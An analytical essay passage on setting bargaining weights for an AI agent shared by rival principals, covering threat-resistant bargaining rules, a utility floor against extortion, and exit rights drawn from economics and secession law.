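With 100 units of compute and a disagreement point of (4, 4), both maximums are 9.17 and the weights are equal. A's jammer moves the disagreement point to (3, 1), which raises A's maximum to 9.95 and B's to 9.54. A's weight is then 0.52, compared with 0.54 under the Nash rule. The jammer is a conditional threat, since it hurts B only if there is no deal, so the rule reduces A's gain but doesn't remove it.

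The condition can also have several solutions. In Critch's cake example, a whole cake is worth 30 to each person and half is worth 20. One solution is to cut the cake in half. Another is a lottery with a three-in-four chance of cutting it in half and a one-in-four chance of giving it all to the first person, which is worth 22.5 to the first person and 15 to the second. A third is the same lottery with the roles reversed. Each person would argue for the solution that favours them.

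Diffractor suggests that they bargain again over which solution to use. If a second failure left each of them with 15, the worst they could get from any of the three solutions, the two lopsided solutions would move to about (20.6, 18.8) and its mirror image. Further rounds would bring both solutions closer to (20, 20). Diffractor hasn't proved that this works in general, and a reader objected that a stubborn party could still threaten to destroy everything over the small remaining difference.

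All the solutions do at least as well for both sides as tossing a coin and letting the winner choose, subject to the loser's right to walk away. Founders could check any proposed weights against this standard. In the compute example, the winner of the toss would take 84 units and leave the loser 16, which gives each principal an average utility of 6.58. Any weight for A between 0.47 and 0.53 gives both principals more than that.

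The rule is harder to extend to three or more principals. Appel first tried combining the two-player formula with the Shapley value, and tested the result on a shared house with a bomb that explodes unless somebody puts a dollar in it. If the bomb counts as a party that loses 1 by not exploding, the rule gives it too little to cover that loss, so it does better by exploding. A small supplier with a dollar of running costs could be in the same position and switch off something everybody needs.

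Appel's solution, "random-order surplus extraction" (ROSE), ranks the parties in random order, lets each extract what it can from those after it, and averages over all the orders. Each party then gets at least what it can guarantee itself. But Appel has not proved that suitable weights always exist when the parties can't pay each other in money. The rule also assumes that everyone knows everyone else's payoffs, and extending it to private information remains an open problem.

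### How much each rule makes parties spend on weapons

A less ambitious approach is to compare existing rules by how much arming they encourage. Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, model two parties who dispute a piece of land. Each divides its people between making guns and productive work. More guns raise a party's chance of winning a fight, but the parties don't fight because both do better by dividing the land according to a rule they know in advance. Guns affect the division only by changing what each side would get in a fight. The parties have no enforceable contract limiting how many guns they make.

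The model includes a third rule, equal sacrifice, for comparison with the egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules. Under equal sacrifice, both sides give up the same amount from their ideals. A side's ideal is the most it could get while leaving the other no worse off than in a fight.

If the parties are identical, all three rules give each half of the land, so both would be better off without guns. But they arm most under the egalitarian rule, less under Kalai–Smorodinsky and least under equal sacrifice. Their final payoffs are lowest under the egalitarian rule and highest under equal sacrifice. Under the egalitarian rule, a party that makes a gun gets the whole benefit of a stronger claim, while both parties share the loss of output. Under equal sacrifice, making a gun lowers the party's own ideal payoff and helps it only indirectly, by lowering the rival's ideal payoff.

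The result assumes that each rule leads to a single equilibrium in which both sides arm equally. In numerical tests with unequal parties, the ranking failed only when the parties differed substantially, and in some of those cases no rule was best for both. Neither the egalitarian nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule was ever best for both. Anbarci and colleagues suggest that public statements against making threats may help to limit arming, even though they can look hypocritical when they come from countries that are arming.

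*Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2017) adds the Nash rule and lets the two sides trade after a settlement. The table shows what the model implies for identical countries if trade makes their resources 41% more productive.

| How they settle the dispute | Share of resources spent on arms | Payoff, as a share of what unarmed trade would give |
|---|---|---|
| War | 50% | 35% |
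| Egalitarian rule | 41% | 59% |
| Nash rule | 37% | 63% |
| Equal sacrifice | 31% | 69% |

Even under the best of these rules, the two sides put almost a third of their resources into weapons. But if trade at least doubles productivity, neither side arms under the equal sacrifice rule. In each side's ideal outcome, its rival then has enough resources to be a good trading partner, so that outcome no longer depends on who would win a war. Both sides still arm under the Nash rule.

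The same pattern appears when A brings its jammer to the talks over compute.

| Rule, with disagreement point (3, 1) | Weight on A | Units to A |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 0.57 | 64 |
| Nash | 0.54 | 58 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.53 | 57 |
| ROSE | 0.52 | 55 |
| Equal sacrifice | 0.51 | 53 |

Equal sacrifice rewards A the least for having a jammer, but it makes lying more profitable. If neither principal has a jammer and B claims to benefit twice as much from compute as it really does, B's sacrifices count double and it receives about 60 units instead of 50. B gains nothing from this lie under the ROSE value or the Nash rule.

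### A floor under the agent's utility

Another approach leaves the bargaining rule alone and changes the agent's utility function. Stuart Armstrong's post *Change utility, reduce extortion* considers a well-meaning AI system whose utility has no lower limit, so a hostile system could threaten it with unlimited harm. Armstrong suggests that the designers find a level of utility that the world would almost certainly not fall below unless someone deliberately caused the harm. They then make the AI system treat everything below that level as equally bad, so an extorter would gain nothing by threatening anything worse than that level.

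If the world falls below the floor, the system still tries to get back above it, but does not prefer a bad outcome to a catastrophic one when both are below the floor. A second version ranks the outcomes below the floor correctly, but makes the floor the point an extorter would aim for. The system's preferences are then strange near the floor, which Armstrong accepts because the system should almost never get there.

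A joint agent could put a similar floor under each principal's utility when it calculates the weights. If the floor were 3, the disagreement point (3, 1) would count as (3, 3), and A would gain nothing from the jammer under the Nash rule. But if the agent also used the floor in its daily decisions, it would assign no value to repairing B's machines if the repair raised B's utility only from 1 to 2.

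The floor would also have to lie below anything that could happen by accident. A flood could damage B's machines as badly as the jammer does, and an accidental power failure could have the same effect as B cutting the electricity. A floor too low to apply to these accidents would also be too low to apply to the corresponding threats. The method therefore suits threats of extraordinary harm better than the more ordinary threats that principals are likely to make.

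Readers of the post also found ways around the floor. An extorter could threaten to withhold an enormous benefit instead of causing harm. An upper limit on utility would prevent that, but Armstrong didn't want to give up the benefits above it. An extorter could also wait until the system was doing very well and then threaten to take everything away. The system might respond by staying below the level at which it expected the threat.

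### Whether a powerful principal would join

A principal with the power to harm the others may refuse to join if the rule gives it no credit for that power. The ROSE value partly answers this objection, because it gives each principal at least what it could guarantee itself alone. Anbarci and colleagues' three rules likewise leave each side at least as well off as it would be in a fight. But a principal whose only strength is a jammer might hold out for a larger weight.

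Whether holding out works for A depends on what it does while it waits. Suppose a payoff one period later is worth 90% of its value today. If A refuses equal weights and demands the 0.54 it would get under the Nash rule, each principal has a payoff of 4 during the wait. A would accept a delay of at most 1.6 periods to gain the extra weight, while B would accept up to 2.1 periods to avoid conceding it, so A is under more pressure to give in. If A also jams B's machines during the wait, A's payoff is 3 and B's is 1, and the limits fall to 1.2 periods for A and 1.0 for B. B is then under more pressure, but A has to actually harm B and lower its own payoff before it has any agreement.

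The objection is stronger if a principal could remove its rivals permanently. In the model by Garfinkel and Syropoulos, both sides always prefer a settlement to war when they meet only once. Over several periods this can change, because the two sides may have to arm again before each new settlement, whereas the winner of a war might never have to. Garfinkel and Syropoulos conjecture that equal sacrifice and the Nash rule keep the peace more easily than the egalitarian rule, because the two sides waste less on weapons. Even under those rules, a principal who expects to win might still prefer to fight.

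B also has to consider that it gets 6.46 if it concedes the higher weight but only 4 if A stays away. A rule that disregards weapons helps mainly by discouraging principals from building new ones, and it cannot undo the cost of a jammer that A already has. The founders could therefore give credit for weapons that exist on a certain date and none for weapons built later. They would have to keep the date secret until it has passed, because announcing it in advance would give every principal a reason to arm before it.

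## Exit rights, and what they cost

If a principal turns down a founding agreement, the others are in the same position as before, but a principal who leaves two years after signing may take engineers and data and destroy what it can't take. The founders can agree in advance on how a principal may leave, how much notice it must give and what it may take. Such an exit right limits the damage from a departure and protects a principal from exploitation, because the others can't force it to accept less than it would get by leaving. But a principal who can leave easily can also use the threat of leaving against the others.

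### What a leaver may take

In the earlier example of defection, a rival has promised B a utility of 7.5, and A would fall to 4 if B left. A would therefore concede a weight of up to 0.70 to keep B. If an exit clause obliged B to hand over its passwords and leave A a working copy of the agent, so that A could reach 6 by itself, A would concede at most 0.57. If A could reach more than 6.61 by itself, it would rather let B go than match the rival's promise.

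The clause also gives the principals a baseline for judging what counts as a threat. B can announce that it will leave on the agreed terms without threatening anyone, but it makes a threat if it says it will wipe the agent's memory when it leaves.

Whether the exit clause protects a principal or gives it leverage depends on how much the principal may take when it leaves. Suppose that splitting up wastes 20 of the 100 units of compute and that the clause gives each principal 40. Each would have a utility of 6.32 after a split, compared with 7.07 under equal weights, so neither gains by leaving. But B would leave rather than accept fewer than 40 units, so A can't gain by pushing B's weight below 0.45. If the clause instead gives B 55 units and A 25, B would have a utility of 7.42 after a split, so it would leave unless its weight rose to about 0.53.

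Because the agent is software, B can take a copy without depriving A of the original. A right to copy makes leaving more attractive for both. If each could reach 6.5 alone with a copy, the range of weights both would accept would shrink from 0.30–0.70 to 0.46–0.54. Neither could then extort much by threatening to leave, but a small quarrel could end the partnership because neither would lose much by leaving.

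### When a threat to leave changes the bargain

*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) describes a model in which two players take turns proposing how to divide a total of 1. As in the strike models, δ measures how patient they are. A player who refuses an offer can either wait and make a counter-offer or leave for good and take an outside option.

If neither has anywhere to go, the player who proposes first gets 1/(1 + δ) and the other gets δ/(1 + δ). With a δ of 0.9, that is 0.53 and 0.47. Now give the second player an outside option:

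- If leaving is worth 0.3, the second player would rather refuse and make a counter-offer, which is worth 0.47. The threat to leave is empty, and the shares stay the same.
- If leaving is worth 0.6, the first player has to offer 0.6 and keeps 0.4. It doesn't have to offer more, because the second player can't do better anywhere else.

Economists call this the outside option principle. A threat to leave matters only if leaving beats the share that the player would get anyway, and then it brings the player roughly what leaving is worth. (If the player who proposes first has the option of 0.6, it gets 0.64, because its opponent also wants to avoid a delay.)

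The table applies the principle to A and B. It also shows what happens if they treat A's option as part of the disagreement point and split the gain over it by the Nash rule, with B's fallback at 4.

| What A gets by leaving | How the principals treat it | Utility of A | Utility of B | Weight on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Outside option | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0.50 |
| 8 | Outside option | 8.00 | 6.00 | 0.57 |
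| 8 | Disagreement point | 8.62 | 5.06 | 0.63 |

Which treatment is right depends on why the two sides want to settle. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares bargainers who are impatient with bargainers who fear that the talks might break down. Both models lead to the Nash solution as these pressures become very small, but the disagreement point differs. For impatient bargainers, it is what they get while they keep arguing, and for those who fear a breakdown, it is what they would get afterwards. If the talks between A and B could collapse by accident and leave A with the rival's 8, A has a claim to more than 8. The founders can avoid this by letting the old agent run during talks and by setting no date on which the partnership ends automatically.

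The outcome also depends on when a player can leave. In the model above, a player must hear an offer before leaving, so the other side always has a last chance to save the deal. Avner Shaked found in 1987 that the outcome becomes unpredictable if players can instead leave as soon as the other side refuses their proposal. He had in mind markets where traders make binding deals by telephone. A trader's claim that an offer is final is credible in only some of the equilibria. An exit clause could therefore require a principal to hear one last offer before leaving.

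### What people do in the laboratory

The two treatments predict different divisions of money. Suppose two people divide $100, and one of them can walk away with $30. If they split the gain over the outside option equally, that person gets $65. Under the outside option principle, the $30 is irrelevant and each gets about $50. If walking away is worth $60, that person gets $80 with an equal split of the gain and $60 under the outside option principle.

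Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, compared the two predictions and reported that the outside option principle did well against the conventional method of splitting the gain. Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied the players' outside options, the cost of delay, the chance that the game would end and who moved first. Their results largely contradicted the game-theoretic predictions, and the players often wasted part of what they could have shared. Players with no outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and players with one seemed to expect this. The theory still had some value, since behaviour tended to differ more where the predictions differed more.

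So B might hold out for more than its position justifies and lose a partner who would have stayed for 8. An outside option can even hurt the principal who has it. In Wickelgren's *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, a seller doesn't know how much a buyer values a good. A buyer who values it little can show this by waiting before responding. If the seller can break off the talks and sell elsewhere, the buyer can't wait as long. Buyers who value the good highly are then less willing to accept at once, and the seller gets less.

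### Weights that move only when somebody would leave

Outside options change over the years, and the principals could adjust the weights each time. Economists who study mutual help in poor villages have worked out an efficient way to do this when nobody can force a member to stay. *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 2002) considers two households whose incomes vary each year. The luckier one helps the other and expects help in return later. A household keeps to the arrangement as long as the future benefits, together with any penalty for breaking it, are worth more than what it gives up today.

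The efficient rule resembles wage contracts in which the wage changes only when one side would otherwise leave. The weights change only when one household would otherwise leave, and then just enough to keep it in the arrangement.

For A and B, the rule might work like this. They start with equal weights. A then gets an offer worth 8, and its weight rises to 0.57. When the offer expires, A keeps the 0.57, because B still has a utility of 6 and would get only 4 by leaving. Two years later B gets an offer worth 7.5, and A's weight falls to 0.47. (This compares payoffs one year at a time. If A's offer would last only a year, A might stay for a smaller increase, since it would keep the extra weight afterwards.)

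Ligon and colleagues show that households can share less risk under a rule like returning to equal weights as soon as A's offer expires, though such a rule might seem fairer. Under it, a household that helps another this year can't receive a larger share in later years as its reward.

### How much insurance the right to leave destroys

The right to leave makes it harder for members to insure one another. *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota 1993) gives an example that fits A and B, because it also uses square-root utility. Suppose that each year a fair coin decides which principal has all 100 units of compute, and that a payoff next year is worth half as much as one today. Sharing equally would give each principal a utility of 7.07 every year, worth 14.14 in total after discounting. But the lucky principal could leave and keep everything, which would give it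 10 this year and an average of 5 in every later year. That is worth 15, so it would leave rather than share equally.

The best arrangement that both principals would keep gives 64 units to the winner of the coin toss and 36 to the other. Their utilities are then 8 and 6, and the larger weight, 0.57, passes to the winner. With no sharing, each would average a utility of 5. The table shows how the result depends on their patience.

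| Value today of a payoff of 1 next year | Units the lucky principal keeps | Units the other gets | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 88 | 12 | 6.41 |
| 0.4 | 78 | 22 | 6.76 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 36 | 7.00 |
| 0.59 or more | 50 | 50 | 7.07 |

So in this example, the right to leave makes patient principals no worse off and impatient ones much worse off. Kocherlakota (1996), in *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment*, proves a general version for two parties in symmetric positions. An efficient arrangement ends in full sharing if they are patient enough, and otherwise risk sharing stays incomplete forever.

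Data from three Indian villages fit this account fairly well. Ligon and colleagues used households' actual incomes to predict their consumption, and in every village their model did better than one in which households share all risks. It fully explained how a household's consumption responded to its income from year to year. It explained differences in average consumption between households less well, since wealthier households consumed less than it predicted.

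Most of these models assume that members leave one at a time. Bold argues in *Implications of Endogenous Group Formation for Efficient Risk-Sharing* that if a group can agree to share its risks, we should expect some of its members to be able to agree to leave together. Preventing such joint departures changes the best arrangement, and what a member who is tempted to leave receives then depends partly on the current incomes of others who are also tempted. OpenAI's staff threatened to leave together in 2023. An exit clause that covers only principals leaving individually would also fail to address joint departures.

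### How exit protects a weak member

Leventoglu, Vanberg and Waggoner (2025) argue in *Federalism, political imbalance, and the right to secession* that the right to leave can make a union possible, whereas in the village models it constrains efficient arrangements. In their model, two states can produce more together than apart, and each year one of them controls the federal government and proposes how to divide what they produce. The other can accept, or refuse and cause a deadlock that harms both.

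Suppose each state produces 10 a year alone, the two produce 24 together, and a deadlock leaves each with 8. The stronger state governs in 80% of years. If nobody can secede, the governing state offers the other state 8 and keeps 16. The weaker state gets 16 in 20% of years and 8 in the rest, for an average of 9.6. It would have 10 alone, so it doesn't join. The stronger state could promise to be more generous, but once the union exists it has no reason to keep the promise.

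Now suppose either state can secede at a cost of 1. An offer of 8 is no longer enough to keep the weaker state. If a payoff next year is worth 0.9 today, the stronger state has to offer about 8.56. The weaker state then averages 10.05 and joins, and neither state ever secedes. The stronger state averages 13.95, slightly less than the 14.4 it would get in a union without secession but much more than the 10 it would have alone.

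In general, let p be the share of years in which the stronger state governs, c the cost of a deadlock to each state, s the cost of seceding, and T how much more the two produce together than in a deadlock. Without a right to secede, the weaker state joins only if

p ≤ 1 − c/T

and with the right it joins if

p < (T − c)/(T − c + s)

Here T is 8, c is 2 and s is 1, so the limits are 75% and about 86%. Above 86% even a right to secede isn't enough. Below about 74% the right makes no difference, because the weaker state governs often enough to want to stay anyway.

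The model leaves out reciprocity, which might sustain a fair division without any right to leave. Neither state can reward past generosity or punish past greed. Leventoglu and colleagues also accept that equal representation and other constitutional safeguards can provide the same protection. They see an advantage in exit because the founders don't have to foresee which interests will need protection or rely on a court to protect them. But leaving also harms the state that leaves, so the right protects only against serious abuses.

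For a joint agent, the model suggests that exit rights matter most when one principal is likely to control amendments. In the earlier example of majority rule, B and C could vote to give A nothing. An exit clause that let A leave with 20 units, enough for a utility of 4.47, would stop them from pushing A's utility below that level.

### Secession and strategic threats

Lawyers and philosophers have similarly argued about whether a constitution should let a region secede. In *Constitutionalism and Secession*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1991) warned that such a right would "create dangers of blackmail, strategic behavior, and exploitation". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Secession*, he thinks a constitution should push citizens to argue about principles and persuade one another. A minority that can secede may instead leave when it loses a vote, or threaten to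 leave in order to veto the majority's decisions.

Sunstein's fear and the argument for protecting weak members both concern the better terms a member can get because it could leave. In the two-state example, the weaker state gets 8.56 instead of 8 for this reason. Someone who compares this with a union nobody can leave may call it blackmail, but it looks more like partial compensation for being out of power when compared with the 10 the weaker state would have had alone.

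In 1991, the philosopher Allen Buchanan proposed a compromise that would allow secession but make it difficult. A region might have to wait before leaving and win a supermajority, much as the US Constitution allows amendments only with supermajorities in Congress and among the states. These hurdles would make it harder to threaten secession over an ordinary lost vote, while a region with a lasting grievance could still leave. Buchanan also thought founders might need to offer a way out to persuade hesitant members to join. *Constitutional Right to Secede and Constitutional Reform* likewise defends a qualified right to secede, as a special kind of constitutional amendment that should encourage majorities and minorities to cooperate.

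Leventoglu and colleagues count only four constitutions with an explicit right to secede, those of Croatia, Ethiopia, Liechtenstein, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. By contrast, 60% of a random sample of 142 international agreements had an exit clause. One possible reason the right is rare in constitutions is that regions don't expect a federation to let them leave, even if its constitution promises to, so unions that depend on a believable right to leave never form. Conquest may be another reason, since many federations began when a dominant power granted regions some autonomy, and such a power has little incentive to add a right to leave.

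Burma shows how weak a written right to leave can be. Its smaller ethnic groups insisted on a right to secede before they would join a federation, and the constitution adopted at independence included one, with a ten-year waiting period. No state had used it when the army seized power in 1962 and set the constitution aside. A joint agent's principals may face the same problem if one of them controls the data centre and can refuse to let the others take anything out.

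A contract that doesn't mention exit may be worse than one that allows or forbids it. *From Catalonia to California*, a study of constitutional law and secession, found that implicit prohibitions increase popular support for secession and violence by secessionists. Ambiguity helped movements gain supporters without improving their chances of success. The study recommends that constitutions address secession directly. Companies that share an AI agent are unlikely to become violent, but they could end up in a long dispute if their contract omits exit and each interprets the omission in its own favour.

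### Notice periods and forfeits

Notice periods work best against a principal who supplies something the others can replace, given time. In the earlier example, A needed two months to find another electricity supplier, and B could raise its own weight to about 0.52 by threatening to cut the power. If B has to keep the power on for two months after giving notice, it loses that leverage. A notice period is less useful if B supplies something irreplaceable, and it gives an angry principal two more months of access to the agent. The founders might therefore take away a departing principal's passwords as soon as it gives notice, while the agent continues to serve it according to its weight.

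B could also break the notice clause, so the others may want to hold something valuable that B would lose by doing so. Ligon and colleagues mention that households might be able to insure each other more if they could post a bond. In the coin-toss example, leaving was worth 15 and equal sharing 14.14, so a deposit worth 0.86 in utility would be enough to keep the lucky principal from leaving. The two could then share equally every year without either losing its deposit.

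But a forfeit also penalises a principal who leaves because the others are exploiting it. In the example of the two states, the weaker one joins only if seceding costs it less than 1.5, so a higher exit fee would prevent the union from forming. If A keeps whatever B forfeits, A may also mistreat B to drive it out. The founders could avoid this by sending forfeited deposits to a charity.

Partners can also make a departing member honour its existing commitments. Britain, for example, had to keep contributing to spending it had agreed to before it left the European Union. This is easier to justify than a penalty because it covers costs that the others took on because they were relying on the departing member. It discourages leaving only as much as is needed to cover those costs.

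### Letting one partner buy out the other

When two partners can no longer work together, a buy-sell clause decides which of them keeps the business. One partner names a price for a half share, and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at that price. Suppose A names the price, and the whole joint agent is worth 80 to A. If A names 40, it comes out 40 ahead whatever B does, because it either sells its half for 40 or pays 40 for B's half and owns the whole. If A names a much lower price to cheat B, B can buy A's half at that price.

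If each partner knows what the agent is worth to the other, the clause still favours whoever names the price. Suppose the agent is worth 80 to A and 60 to B. If A names a price slightly above 30, B prefers to sell, and A is left with almost 50 after paying. If B names a price slightly below 40, A prefers to buy and is left with just over 40. B gets nearly 10 more than when A names the price.

If neither partner knows how much the agent is worth to the other, it can go to the partner who values it less. Suppose the agent is worth 80 to A, and A knows only that it is worth between 0 and 100 to B, with every value equally likely. A's best price is then 32.5, because A will probably be the buyer and wants to pay less. B buys if the agent is worth more than 65 to it. There is a 15% chance that B's value is between 65 and 80, in which case B gets the agent although it is worth more to A.

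The economists Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed in 1987 that partners with equal or nearly equal shares can ensure that the business goes to whoever values it most. For example, two equal partners could submit sealed bids, and the higher bidder would take the business and pay half of its bid to the other partner. No such procedure works if one partner owns everything and the other might value the business more. The result assumes that the partners are in similar positions, that each knows only its own valuation, and that they can afford to pay.

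Rival principals may fail the last condition. If the agent is worth 80 to each of them but A can raise only 20, B can name a price of 21 for a half share. A can't buy, so it has to sell for about half of what its share is worth. B could then extort A by threatening to trigger the buy-sell clause whenever A is short of cash. A could protect itself with a clause that gives it six months to find a lender.

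A buyout also leaves one principal with the whole agent. Two companies that share office software may not mind that. But the rival nations in Critch's example wanted a shared system so that neither would have to race to build its own, and money might not compensate a nation for losing control of a powerful AI system to its rival. The nations might prefer a clause that gives each of them a copy of the agent, or one that shuts it down.

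### Withdrawals from international organisations

States can usually leave international organisations, but they rarely do, given how many memberships they hold. In a 2019 article, the political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas counted about 200 withdrawals from 493 organisations since 1945. They found that states were more likely to leave when their preferences had moved away from those of the other members and when other states had left, and that nationalism was not the main driver.

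In a later book on exit from international organisations, the two argue that states often use exit to negotiate changes in an organisation, and that leaving damages a state's reputation and its cooperation with others elsewhere. Because of this damage, many threats to leave should be empty. But a count of withdrawals can't show how often threats succeed, because a state that gets what it wants usually stays.

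The United States won better terms from the Universal Postal Union, the United Nations agency that coordinates international mail, by threatening to leave. The union's rates let sellers in China and elsewhere send small packets to American customers cheaply. In October 2018 the United States gave the required year's notice that it would leave and set its own rates. In September 2019, a few weeks before the notice ran out, the members agreed to its main demand, letting it set its own rates for incoming packets from July 2020, and it stayed. The threat was believable because the United States seemed ready to leave. The year's notice gave the other members time to prepare for its departure, but they used it to negotiate.
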